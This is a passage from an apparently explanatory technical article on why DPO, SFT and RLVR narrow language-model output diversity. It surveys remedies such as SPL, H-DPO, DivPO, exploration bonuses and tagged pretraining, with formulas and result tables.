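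Preference data can show no disagreement even when people disagree. If 60% of people prefer one answer and the dataset records a single judgement, that comparison cannot show any disagreement. With three independent judgements, all three agree 28% of the time. DPO then fits a mild majority preference as if it were certain, unless similar comparisons elsewhere in the data go the other way. In practice, training stops after a finite number of steps, so the rejected answer keeps some probability. How much it keeps depends on when training stops as well as on β.

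### Probability that moves to other answers

The DPO loss also depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers being compared, so the loss can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose the preferred and rejected answers each start with a probability of 20%. If they drop to 2% and 0.002%, the preferred answer becomes a thousand times as likely as the rejected one and the loss falls, but about 38 percentage points of probability have moved to answers outside the comparison.

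Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the preferred answer's probability likelihood displacement. They studied it in a very simple setting, where a model says whether it agrees with a statement using a single token. They briefly trained each model to give the preferred token, then applied DPO to one prompt. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

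| Model | Preferred and rejected tokens | Preferred token's probability | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

Moving probability from "Yes" to "yes" is harmless, but moving it from "No" to "Yes" reverses the answer. Such reversals tended to happen when the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings.

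Razin and colleagues trace this to how the model represents tokens. The model stores a vector for each token, and a token's logit is high when its vector points in the same direction as the model's hidden state. DPO moves the hidden state along the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Suppose "No" is (−1, 0), "Never" is (−1, 1) and "Yes" is (1, −1). If "No" is preferred to "Never", the hidden state moves along (0, −1), which lowers the logit of "Never", leaves that of "No" unchanged and raises that of "Yes". The component that the two negative words share cancels out in the subtraction, so the update does nothing to keep the answer negative.

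The same effect occurs with longer answers. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Leaving out pairs whose preferred and rejected answers had very similar hidden states largely prevented the drop.

Displacement doesn't always reduce diversity. If the displaced probability goes to one answer that was already common, outputs become more alike. If it spreads over many unusual answers, diversity scores may rise while quality falls. Either way, displacement makes the formula for π* an unreliable guide to what DPO produces from a limited set of comparisons.

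### A preference for familiar text

The explanations so far depend on how training uses preferences. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the narrowing to the preferences themselves. They argue that annotators systematically favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias and link to findings in cognitive psychology.

A simple way to model the bias is to add α log π_ref(y) to the true reward, where α measures how strongly people favour text that the reference model considers likely. The optimum becomes

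π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp( r_true(y)/β )

Equally good answers no longer keep their original probability ratio. Suppose α = 0.1 and one answer is nine times as likely as another of equal quality. The bias gives the likelier answer an extra reward of 0.22, so annotators choose it about 55% of the time. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 2, and training turns the 9:1 ratio into 81:1. At β = 0.05 the exponent is 3, and the ratio becomes 729:1. A bias that is hard to notice in any single judgement can therefore make a model's outputs much narrower.

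Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias in existing preference datasets. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), they found that annotators tended to favour responses to which base models assigned higher probability, even among responses matched for correctness. This supports the account, but two correct responses can still differ in clarity or tone. If likely text is also easier to read, some of the apparent bias is a reasonable judgement of quality.

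The account also led Zhang and colleagues to a prompting method that asks the model for several responses with their probabilities. VentureBeat, a technology news site, gives the wording as "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities, sampled from the full distribution." If a user asks for one joke about coffee, the most typical response is the most familiar joke, but a typical response to a request for several jokes with their probabilities has to contain a range of jokes. Zhang and colleagues report that the method raised diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking directly.

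If a prompt can bring back this much variety, post-training hadn't erased it from the model. But the improvement might come simply from asking for a list, which also helped with West and Potts's random numbers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared list prompts with and without probabilities on a set of simple questions with many possible answers. The table gives the coverage score, in percent, after up to 100 answers:

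| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request for a list | 92.4 | 92.8 |
| The same, with probabilities | 93.8 | 87.2 |
| System prompt, without probabilities | 83.0 | 76.3 |
| Original verbalized-sampling prompt | 89.3 | 77.6 |

Adding probabilities helped in three of the four comparisons, but with both models the original prompt did worse than an ordinary request for a list. Most of the benefit on these questions seems to come from producing many answers together. Creative writing may be different, because it has no fixed set of answers to list.

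The prompt's success is therefore weak evidence that typicality bias caused the narrowing, since the prompt would help whatever the cause. A more direct test would be to train two models on preference data of the same quality, one on data with the bias and the other on data where annotators chose familiar and unfamiliar responses equally often. Typicality bias also can't explain diversity loss during SFT, which doesn't use preferences. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that SFT could raise or lower diversity towards the level of its training data, depending on the model and dataset.

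### What "inherent" could mean

Some loss of diversity is inherent in preference training, because a model that learns to avoid outputs people reject must produce them less often. But preference training doesn't have to narrow the range of answers on which people are divided. The optimum proposed by Xiao and colleagues gives each answer a probability proportional to its support, and the standard objective has the same optimum when the reference model is uniform and β = 1.

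The claim is too strong if it means that the standard objective always narrows outputs. The objective often does, because a β below 1 in the formula exaggerates people's preferences when rewards are on the Bradley–Terry scale. But it can also increase variety. If a model gives one answer nine times as often as another, and the rarer answer's reward is higher by β log 9, the objective makes the two equally likely. It can't do this for answers with equal rewards if the model started out favoring one of them.

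The evidence best fits the weaker claim that current data and settings usually narrow outputs. DPO's effect on the Olmo 3 models differed widely between the Think and Instruct lines. In the Think line, Karouzos and colleagues found that DPO slightly increased diversity on three mathematics and programming tasks, which would not happen if DPO always narrowed outputs.

A developer can address some of these causes by choosing a different β or collecting several judgements for each pair. Typicality bias is harder to remove because it comes from the annotators. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve this bias, and that collecting more preference data doesn't remove it.

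## Experiments with training methods meant to keep diversity

Researchers have tested whether preference training necessarily narrows a model's outputs by changing the penalty, the preference pairs, the reward or the training data. Averaging an early and a late SFT checkpoint had already recovered most of the lost pass@k in mathematics, but that experiment didn't involve preferences.

A training method meant to keep diversity has to produce single answers about as good as the standard method's, give more varied answers to the same prompt, and let a search solve more problems with the same number of candidates. Raising the temperature also increases variety but makes answers worse, so the fairest comparison is with a standard model at its best temperature.

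### Splitting the KL penalty

The KL penalty combines two quantities:

KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

H(π) is the entropy of the trained model, the average of −log π(y) over its own outputs. It is high when the model spreads its probability widely. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log π_ref(y) over the same outputs. It is high when those outputs are unlikely under the reference model. The standard objective gives both terms the weight β, so a developer can't reward entropy more strongly without also strengthening the penalty on outputs that are unlikely under the reference model.

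Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give the two parts separate weights. Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

The matching change to the DPO loss puts α in front of the trained model's log-ratio and leaves β in front of the reference model's:

L = −E[ log σ( α log( π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x) ) − β log( π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

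Setting α equal to β gives ordinary DPO. In general, the best possible model is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp( r(y)/α )

which is the standard optimum raised to the power β/α and rescaled. Slocum and colleagues call α/β the global temperature, because it acts on the probabilities of whole texts in the way that ordinary temperature acts on single tokens.

Omura and colleagues' H-DPO makes the same split. They write the weight on the entropy as αβ, so their α equals the global temperature in SPL. But they designed H-DPO mainly for values of α below 1, which make the model's distribution sharper than DPO would.

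A third method, f-DPO, keeps a single weight and changes the divergence. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Beyond Reverse KL*. The penalty becomes the average of f(π/π_ref) over the reference model's outputs, where f is a convex function, and the derivative f′ replaces the logarithm in the loss:

L = −E[ log σ( β f′( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β f′( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

Setting f(u) = u log u gives ordinary DPO, while f(u) = −log u gives the forward KL divergence, with f′(u) = −1/u. The magnitude of this derivative grows without limit as u approaches zero, which strongly discourages the model from assigning near-zero probability to anything that the reference model produces.

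The earlier example of two equally likely answers, one of which 60% of people prefer, shows the effect of each change. At β = 0.1, perfect training would produce the more popular answer this often:

| Training target | More popular answer |
|---|---|
| H-DPO, α = 0.9 | 98.9% |
| DPO | 98.3% |
| SPL, α/β = 1.2 | 96.7% |
| f-DPO with forward KL | 89.2% |
| SPL, α/β = 2 | 88.4% |
| SPL, α/β = 10 | 60.0% |

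SPL also reduces the differences in probability that come from the reference model. If the reference model gives two equally rewarded answers probabilities in a 9:1 ratio, DPO's optimum keeps that ratio, while SPL with α/β = 2 reduces it to 3:1. SPL does this to both good and bad answers, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues' fix evens out only the good ones.

That could be dangerous if training reached the optimum. Suppose a model writes one sensible text 99% of the time and otherwise writes one of a million equally likely pieces of nonsense. A global temperature of 2 raises the probability of each piece of nonsense relative to the sensible text, so that nonsense makes up 99% of the output. If the model's first token decides between the two, an ordinary temperature of 2, applied to each token separately, would give nonsense only 9% of the time.

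Slocum and colleagues point out that a global temperature never changes which text is most likely, but bad texts are so numerous that a model could still produce them most of the time. In their experiments, though, SPL never produced mostly nonsense, even at a global temperature of 11. This is probably because the preference pairs contain few unreadable answers, so training does little to make such answers more likely. The method therefore depends in practice on training that stops well short of its theoretical target.

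### Testing the split penalties

Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on human comparisons between chatbot answers, once with DPO and several times with SPL. They paired three measures of quality with three measures of diversity among 16 answers to the same prompt. In all nine pairings, SPL gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO with ordinary temperature scaling. When they also added a filter such as top-p or min-p to DPO, SPL still beat every alternative in six of the nine pairings.

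Quality fell as the global temperature rose. Setting α = 1, which here means a global temperature of 10, would reproduce people's preferences exactly, but the best results came from values between that and ordinary DPO. Slocum and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the preference data is noisy. People disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in this dataset, and if much of that disagreement comes from carelessness, a model that matches the split also reproduces the mistakes.

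To test search, they trained a Mistral-7B SFT model on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and drew 128 solutions to each of 200 GSM8K problems and 200 MATH problems. They counted a problem as solved if any solution was correct, so their "best-of-N" is pass@N. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On hard ones, both SPL and a higher token temperature overtook it as the number of samples grew.

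The gap was largest on the hard GSM8K problems, those on which Mistral-7B-Instruct needed more than 64 attempts. With 128 samples, SPL did 10% better than ordinary DPO and 4% better than DPO with a raised temperature. SPL needed 84 samples to match 128 from ordinary DPO, and 106 to match 128 from DPO with a raised temperature. Raising the temperature, which requires no retraining, therefore achieved more than half of SPL's improvement over ordinary DPO.

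Omura and colleagues used almost the same starting model and the same preference data, but found that less entropy helped. The table gives accuracy with one answer, followed by the entropy per token of sampled answers at temperature 1:

| Training | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.4% | 28.8% | 59.6% | 1.32 |
| H-DPO, α = 0.95 | 27.8% | 30.7% | 60.2% | 1.22 |
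| H-DPO, α = 0.9 | 28.8% | 29.6% | 60.9% | 1.11 |
| H-DPO, α = 0.8 | 28.7% | 27.8% | 59.9% | 0.98 |

The improvements are small. On GSM8K the standard errors are about two points, as large as most of the differences. With a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy on HumanEval fell from 2.7% to below 1%.

H-DPO with α = 0.9 and β = 0.01 puts a weight of 0.009 on the entropy. Omura and colleagues tested whether DPO would do as well with β lowered to 0.009, but it scored only 25.1% on GSM8K. Changing the balance between the two parts of the penalty therefore had a different effect from weakening both.

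They also tested each model at several temperatures. With a smaller α, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, fell more slowly as the temperature rose. At the same accuracy, the H-DPO model's answers had higher entropy than the DPO model's. Training for a sharper distribution can thus allow more variety when sampling at a higher temperature, although the extra entropy on multiple-choice questions may just be different wordings of the same reasoning.

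On GSM8K, values of α below 1 generally improved pass@k. On HumanEval, they made almost no difference at large k, and α = 1.1, which raises entropy, gave the best results with more than 100 attempts. The conflict with SPL on GSM8K may be smaller than it looks, because Omura and colleagues averaged over 200 test problems of every difficulty. Slocum and colleagues also found that DPO did better than higher entropy on all but the hard problems. The two groups used different values of β too, 0.01 and 0.1.

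According to Omura and colleagues, f-DPO's developers argue that moving from the standard divergence towards the forward KL increases diversity but reduces performance. Slocum and colleagues tried a range of these divergences and stopped at the forward KL because answers beyond it were incoherent. This result agrees with Xiao and colleagues' proof that choosing another divergence from this family doesn't prevent preference collapse.

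### Choosing rare answers as examples

A developer can also leave the DPO loss alone and change the pairs it learns from. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, do this with a method they call DivPO:

1. The model generates a pool of answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Answers close to the top score form one group, and answers close to the bottom score form another. A setting ρ fixes how close, as a percentage of the range between the two scores.
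3. The preferred answer is the most unusual one in the top group, and the rejected answer is the most typical one in the bottom group.

Suppose a pool contains a common answer scoring 0.9, a rare one scoring 0.85, a common one scoring 0.2 and a rare one scoring 0.1. Ordinary selection pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, so the model learns to prefer the common 0.9 answer to the rare 0.1 answer. With ρ = 25%, DivPO puts answers scoring at least 0.7 in the top group and those scoring at most 0.3 in the bottom group. It then pairs the rare answer from the top group (0.85) with the common one from the bottom group (0.2), giving up a little quality to favour the rarer answer.

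The threshold is relative to the pool, so if every answer is poor, the preferred one is poor too, and probably odd. How odd depends on how rarity is measured. Lanchantin and colleagues tried using the model's own probability for the answer, the frequency of the answer's words, and a rating from another language model.

In one task, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The original model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Diversity was measured as the number of distinct names, cities or occupations divided by the number of valid outputs. Averaged over the three attributes, the best DivPO model's diversity was 30% higher than the original model's and 46% higher than that of a model trained with DPO on pairs generated during training. The DivPO model's outputs also scored better than the DPO model's on a separate reward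 model.

DPO reduced diversity even though nothing in its training data favoured one name over another. The pairs only contrasted correctly formatted outputs with badly formatted ones, so the standard optimum would have kept the names in their original proportions. Random drift could explain the narrowing, as in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with the numbers 1 and 2.

In this task, all correctly formatted outputs had the same reward, so DivPO trained the model to prefer rare valid descriptions of people to common ones that were equally valid. That works when any name is acceptable, but in mathematics the most common answer is often common because it is correct.

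Lanchantin and colleagues also report a 74.6% increase in diversity for stories, with win rates similar to those of the standard methods. These tasks have no correct answer, so they can't show whether a search would solve more problems.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DARLING, which applies a related idea to reinforcement learning. DARLING includes both quality and diversity in the reward, whereas DivPO encourages diversity through its choice of pairs.

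### Training for the best of several attempts

If people will sample a model k times, a developer could train it on pass@k directly. For one problem with success rate p, the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the training update, is

∇[ 1 − (1 − p)^k ] = k (1 − p)^(k−1) · ∇p

Because the pass@k curve flattens as p rises, the factor in front of ∇p is close to k when p is small and close to zero when p is large. With k = 10, the factor is 9.1 for a problem the model solves 1% of the time and 0.02 for one it solves half the time.

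The other factor, ∇p, also depends on p. If a single score z controls the success rate through p = σ(z), a small change in z changes p at the rate p(1 − p). Multiplying the two factors gives the full strength of the update:

| Success rate p | Training on pass@1 | Training on pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.349 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.005 |
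| 0.9 | 0.090 | less than 0.000001 |

Ordinary training has the largest effect on problems that the model solves half the time. Training on pass@k has the largest effect on problems that the model solves with probability 1/(k + 1), which is 1/11 for pass@10. Neither helps with problems that the model never solves.

On a single problem, the extra factor is positive, so both objectives push p in the same direction. The choice between them matters because all problems share the same weights, so an update that helps on one problem can hurt on another. Training on pass@k favors a small gain on hard problems even if it lowers the success rate on easy ones.

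Slocum and colleagues use the same slope to explain why SPL helps most on hard problems with many samples. They also cite Jensen's inequality to argue that a larger variance in p can raise the overall success rate. But the inequality implies that, for a given average p, the overall rate is highest when p is equal across problems. SPL can still raise the overall rate if it increases p on hard problems enough to outweigh its losses elsewhere.

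The same reasoning extends to graded scores. Chow and colleagues (2024) proposed fine-tuning a model to improve the answer that best-of-n would select, rather than its average answer. An answer better than half of the model's answers has about one chance in 33,000 of being the best of 16, because the other 15 would all have to be worse. For an answer better than 90% of them, the chance is 21%. Such training therefore depends almost entirely on the model's best answers, and a model that produces many mediocre answers can still score well if it occasionally produces excellent ones.

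### Rewarding new answers during reinforcement learning

Methods for RLVR can reward variety more directly, because a program can tell whether two final answers are the same. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, first studied how variety disappears during training. They ran GRPO on mathematics problems and recorded every answer the model sampled during the runs. They then drew the same number of answers from the starting model without training it.

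The model trained with GRPO solved problems faster at first, but the same model without that training eventually solved more of them. The trained model also gave fewer distinct answers to problems it had never solved. When every answer to a problem is wrong, all the answers get the same reward and provide no training signal for GRPO, so the drop in diversity must have come from training on other problems. Song and colleagues call this the transfer of diversity degradation. It helps explain why RLVR can lower pass@k even though reaching the RLVR optimum on any single training problem would not.

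Song and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy. Historical exploration adds a bonus for answers that have been rare throughout training. If the model has given answer a to problem x a total of N(x, a) times, the bonus is

b(x, a) = min( 1, 1/√N(x, a) )

This helped the model solve more training problems but did not reliably improve test results, perhaps because it kept rewarding answers that the checker had already rejected. A better version subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus the first three times it appears, zero the fourth time, and a negative bonus after that.

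Batch exploration looks only at the current group of n answers to a problem, and penalises each by the share of the group that repeats it:

b_i = −(1/n) · (number of other answers in the group equal to answer i)

If five of eight answers are the same, each of the five gets a penalty of 4/8, and an answer that appears once gets none. The penalty also applies to correct answers, so its weight has to be small enough for correctness to matter more.

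They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the Qwen-2.5-7B base model on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and the harder DAPO, with three runs per setting. The table shows average scores on four test sets, in percent, with GRPO on the left of each arrow and batch exploration on the right:

| Model and training set | Pass@1, end of training | Pass@32, end of training | Pass@32, best checkpoint |
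|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 21.5 → 23.8 | 39.5 → 42.6 | 46.5 → 46.7 |
| Llama, DAPO | 19.6 → 22.7 | 36.2 → 41.0 | 47.4 → 46.9 |
| Qwen, MATH | 38.1 → 38.2 | 59.3 → 61.0 | 63.4 → 62.9 |
| Qwen, DAPO | 39.9 → 41.2 | 58.0 → 59.4 | 62.7 → 63.1 |

At the end of training, batch exploration was ahead on both measures in every setting. At the best checkpoint, the two methods had about the same pass@32, so the penalty slowed the late decline in pass@32 but did not raise its peak. GRPO's best pass@32 was higher than batch exploration's final score in all four rows, so a developer who cared only about pass@32 could have done better by stopping GRPO early than by running batch exploration to the end.

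Batch exploration added variety on unsolved problems, where variety was most useful. In groups of eight answers from the Qwen model trained on DAPO, the average number of distinct answers to these problems rose from 4.8 to 5.4. The average for solved problems stayed at 2.3.

Counting final answers is practical because there are few of them, fewer than 50 per problem on average even in a large sample. It would not work for essays or programs, where almost every output is unique. Tuyls and colleagues avoid this limit by adding a version of their novelty score, computed from the model's hidden states, to the reward:

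reward for answer i = r(x, y_i) + c · h_iᵀ Σ⁻¹ h_i, where Σ = λI + the sum of h_j h_jᵀ over the whole group

The constant c sets the size of the bonus. If four answers in a group of five have the same vector of length 1, the fifth answer's vector is at right angles to theirs, and λ = 1, the four each score 0.2 and the fifth scores 0.5. The bonus is added to the reward, so an unusual wrong answer gets it too. Multiplying novelty by correctness would give wrong answers nothing, but it would also give the model no signal on problems it can't yet solve.

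With Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary GRPO raised pass@k at small k but lowered it below the starting model's at large k. The model trained with the novelty bonus roughly matched or beat both the GRPO model and the starting model at every k. On AIME 2024, it did as well with 80 samples as the GRPO model did with 256. Across three mathematics benchmarks, it matched the GRPO model's pass@256 with 3 to 13 times fewer samples.

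This is the clearest improvement in search at an equal number of candidates, but it covers only the reinforcement learning stage. The starting model had already been through instruction training, so the result doesn't show that the bonus would restore diversity lost before reinforcement learning. The training also didn't use human preferences.

### Learning a range of plans before post-training

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, look for the cause of mode collapse in the data. They first compared base and instruct models from the Qwen2.5 family (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) and the Llama 3 family (1 to 70 billion). Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time", and a language model labelled each story on eight attributes, such as location, genre and the main character's name. The diversity score is the average entropy of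 these labels.

Larger models wrote more varied stories if they were base models but less varied ones if they were instruct models. Researchers first reported this reversal using NoveltyBench, a benchmark that tests whether models can give several different valid answers, and the 2026 results replicate and extend that finding. Asking for several stories in one response increased variety but did not eliminate the gap between base and instruct models. With that prompt, variety stayed about the same across sizes for the Llama instruct models but still declined with size for the Qwen ones.

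Springer and colleagues suggest that larger models lose more diversity because they fit the fine-tuning data more closely. If the example answers cover a narrow range of subjects, a model that imitates them well will write about the same narrow range. In their SFT runs, models that fitted the data better or were trained on more examples produced less diverse outputs.

Their remedy separates what an answer is about from how the model writes it. Let z be a short description of an answer's content, such as its topic, setting and characters. The intended model is

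π(y|x) = Σ over z of R(z|x) · Q(y|x, z)

R is the range of content that the model learned in pretraining, and Q is the way of answering that it learns from the fine-tuning examples. If the base model sets its stories in a hundred cities and the examples use only two, ordinary SFT teaches the model to use those two. The intended model still uses all hundred and learns from the examples only how to write a good story set in any of them.

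To build this, Springer and colleagues had a language model write short tags for every passage of the pretraining text and placed them before the passage. During SFT, each example contained the prompt, the tags for its answer and the answer, but the loss ignored nearly all of the tags, so little in the training pushed the model to change which tags it would produce. The finished model writes tags first and then an answer based on them, much as PlanSearch writes a plan before a program.

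They trained models of three sizes from scratch. The table shows the diversity of their stories:

| Model | 0.6B | 1B | 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, standard pretraining | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Standard SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| SFT with tags | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| SFT with tags, but none at generation | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

At 2.5 billion parameters, the new method removed about 85% of the diversity loss. Its average accuracy on nine reasoning and knowledge tests was 62.3%, compared with 62.4% for standard SFT, and its accuracy on GSM8K was 36.4%, compared with 35.4%. These results are good for both quality and diversity, but the small models only partly reproduce the pattern in the released models. Diversity after standard SFT was almost the same at the smallest and largest sizes, and the gap to the base model was widest at the middle sizes.

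A controlled test supports the explanation based on data. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the largest model on sets of about 200,000 simple stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. With standard SFT, the variety of topics in the model's own stories followed the variety in the training set. With tags, it depended much less on the training set. When the training sets varied in the narrator's persona instead of the topic, the variety in the tagged model's stories hardly depended on the training set.

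The method's main drawback is that it requires new pretraining on tagged text. With an ordinary base model of 1 billion parameters, adding tags only during SFT raised diversity from 6.64 to 7.06, about 40% of the full method's improvement. The experiments also stop at SFT, so they don't show whether later preference training would narrow the choice of tags. For mathematics, Springer and colleagues suggest tags that name a proof strategy or key idea, which would be closer to what a search needs, but leave this to future work.

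### Quality, diversity and search compared

The table compares each method with the standard version of the same training. The scores use different tasks and scales, so they aren't comparable across methods. The largest model trained in these experiments has 8 billion parameters.

| Method and baseline | Quality of one answer | Output diversity | Search with equal numbers of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
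| SPL against DPO | Lower on easy and medium mathematics; falls as α/β rises | Higher | 10% better on hard GSM8K problems at 128 samples; worse on easy and medium ones |
| H-DPO, α = 0.9, against DPO | Slightly higher on most tests | Lower at temperature 1; higher at equal accuracy on MMLU-Pro | Better on GSM8K; about equal on HumanEval at large k |
| DivPO against DPO | Similar or higher | 46% higher for invented people | No correct answers to find in these tasks |
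| Batch exploration against GRPO, end of training | Pass@1 higher by 0.1 to 3.1 points | 3.2 distinct answers in eight, against 2.9 | Pass@32 higher by 1.4 to 4.8 points; no consistent gain at the best checkpoint |
| Novelty bonus against GRPO | About equal | More novel answers, as judged by the starting model | 80 samples match 256 on AIME 2024 |
| Tags against standard SFT, 2.5B | About equal | 8.30 against 6.88 for stories | Not measured in the main experiments |
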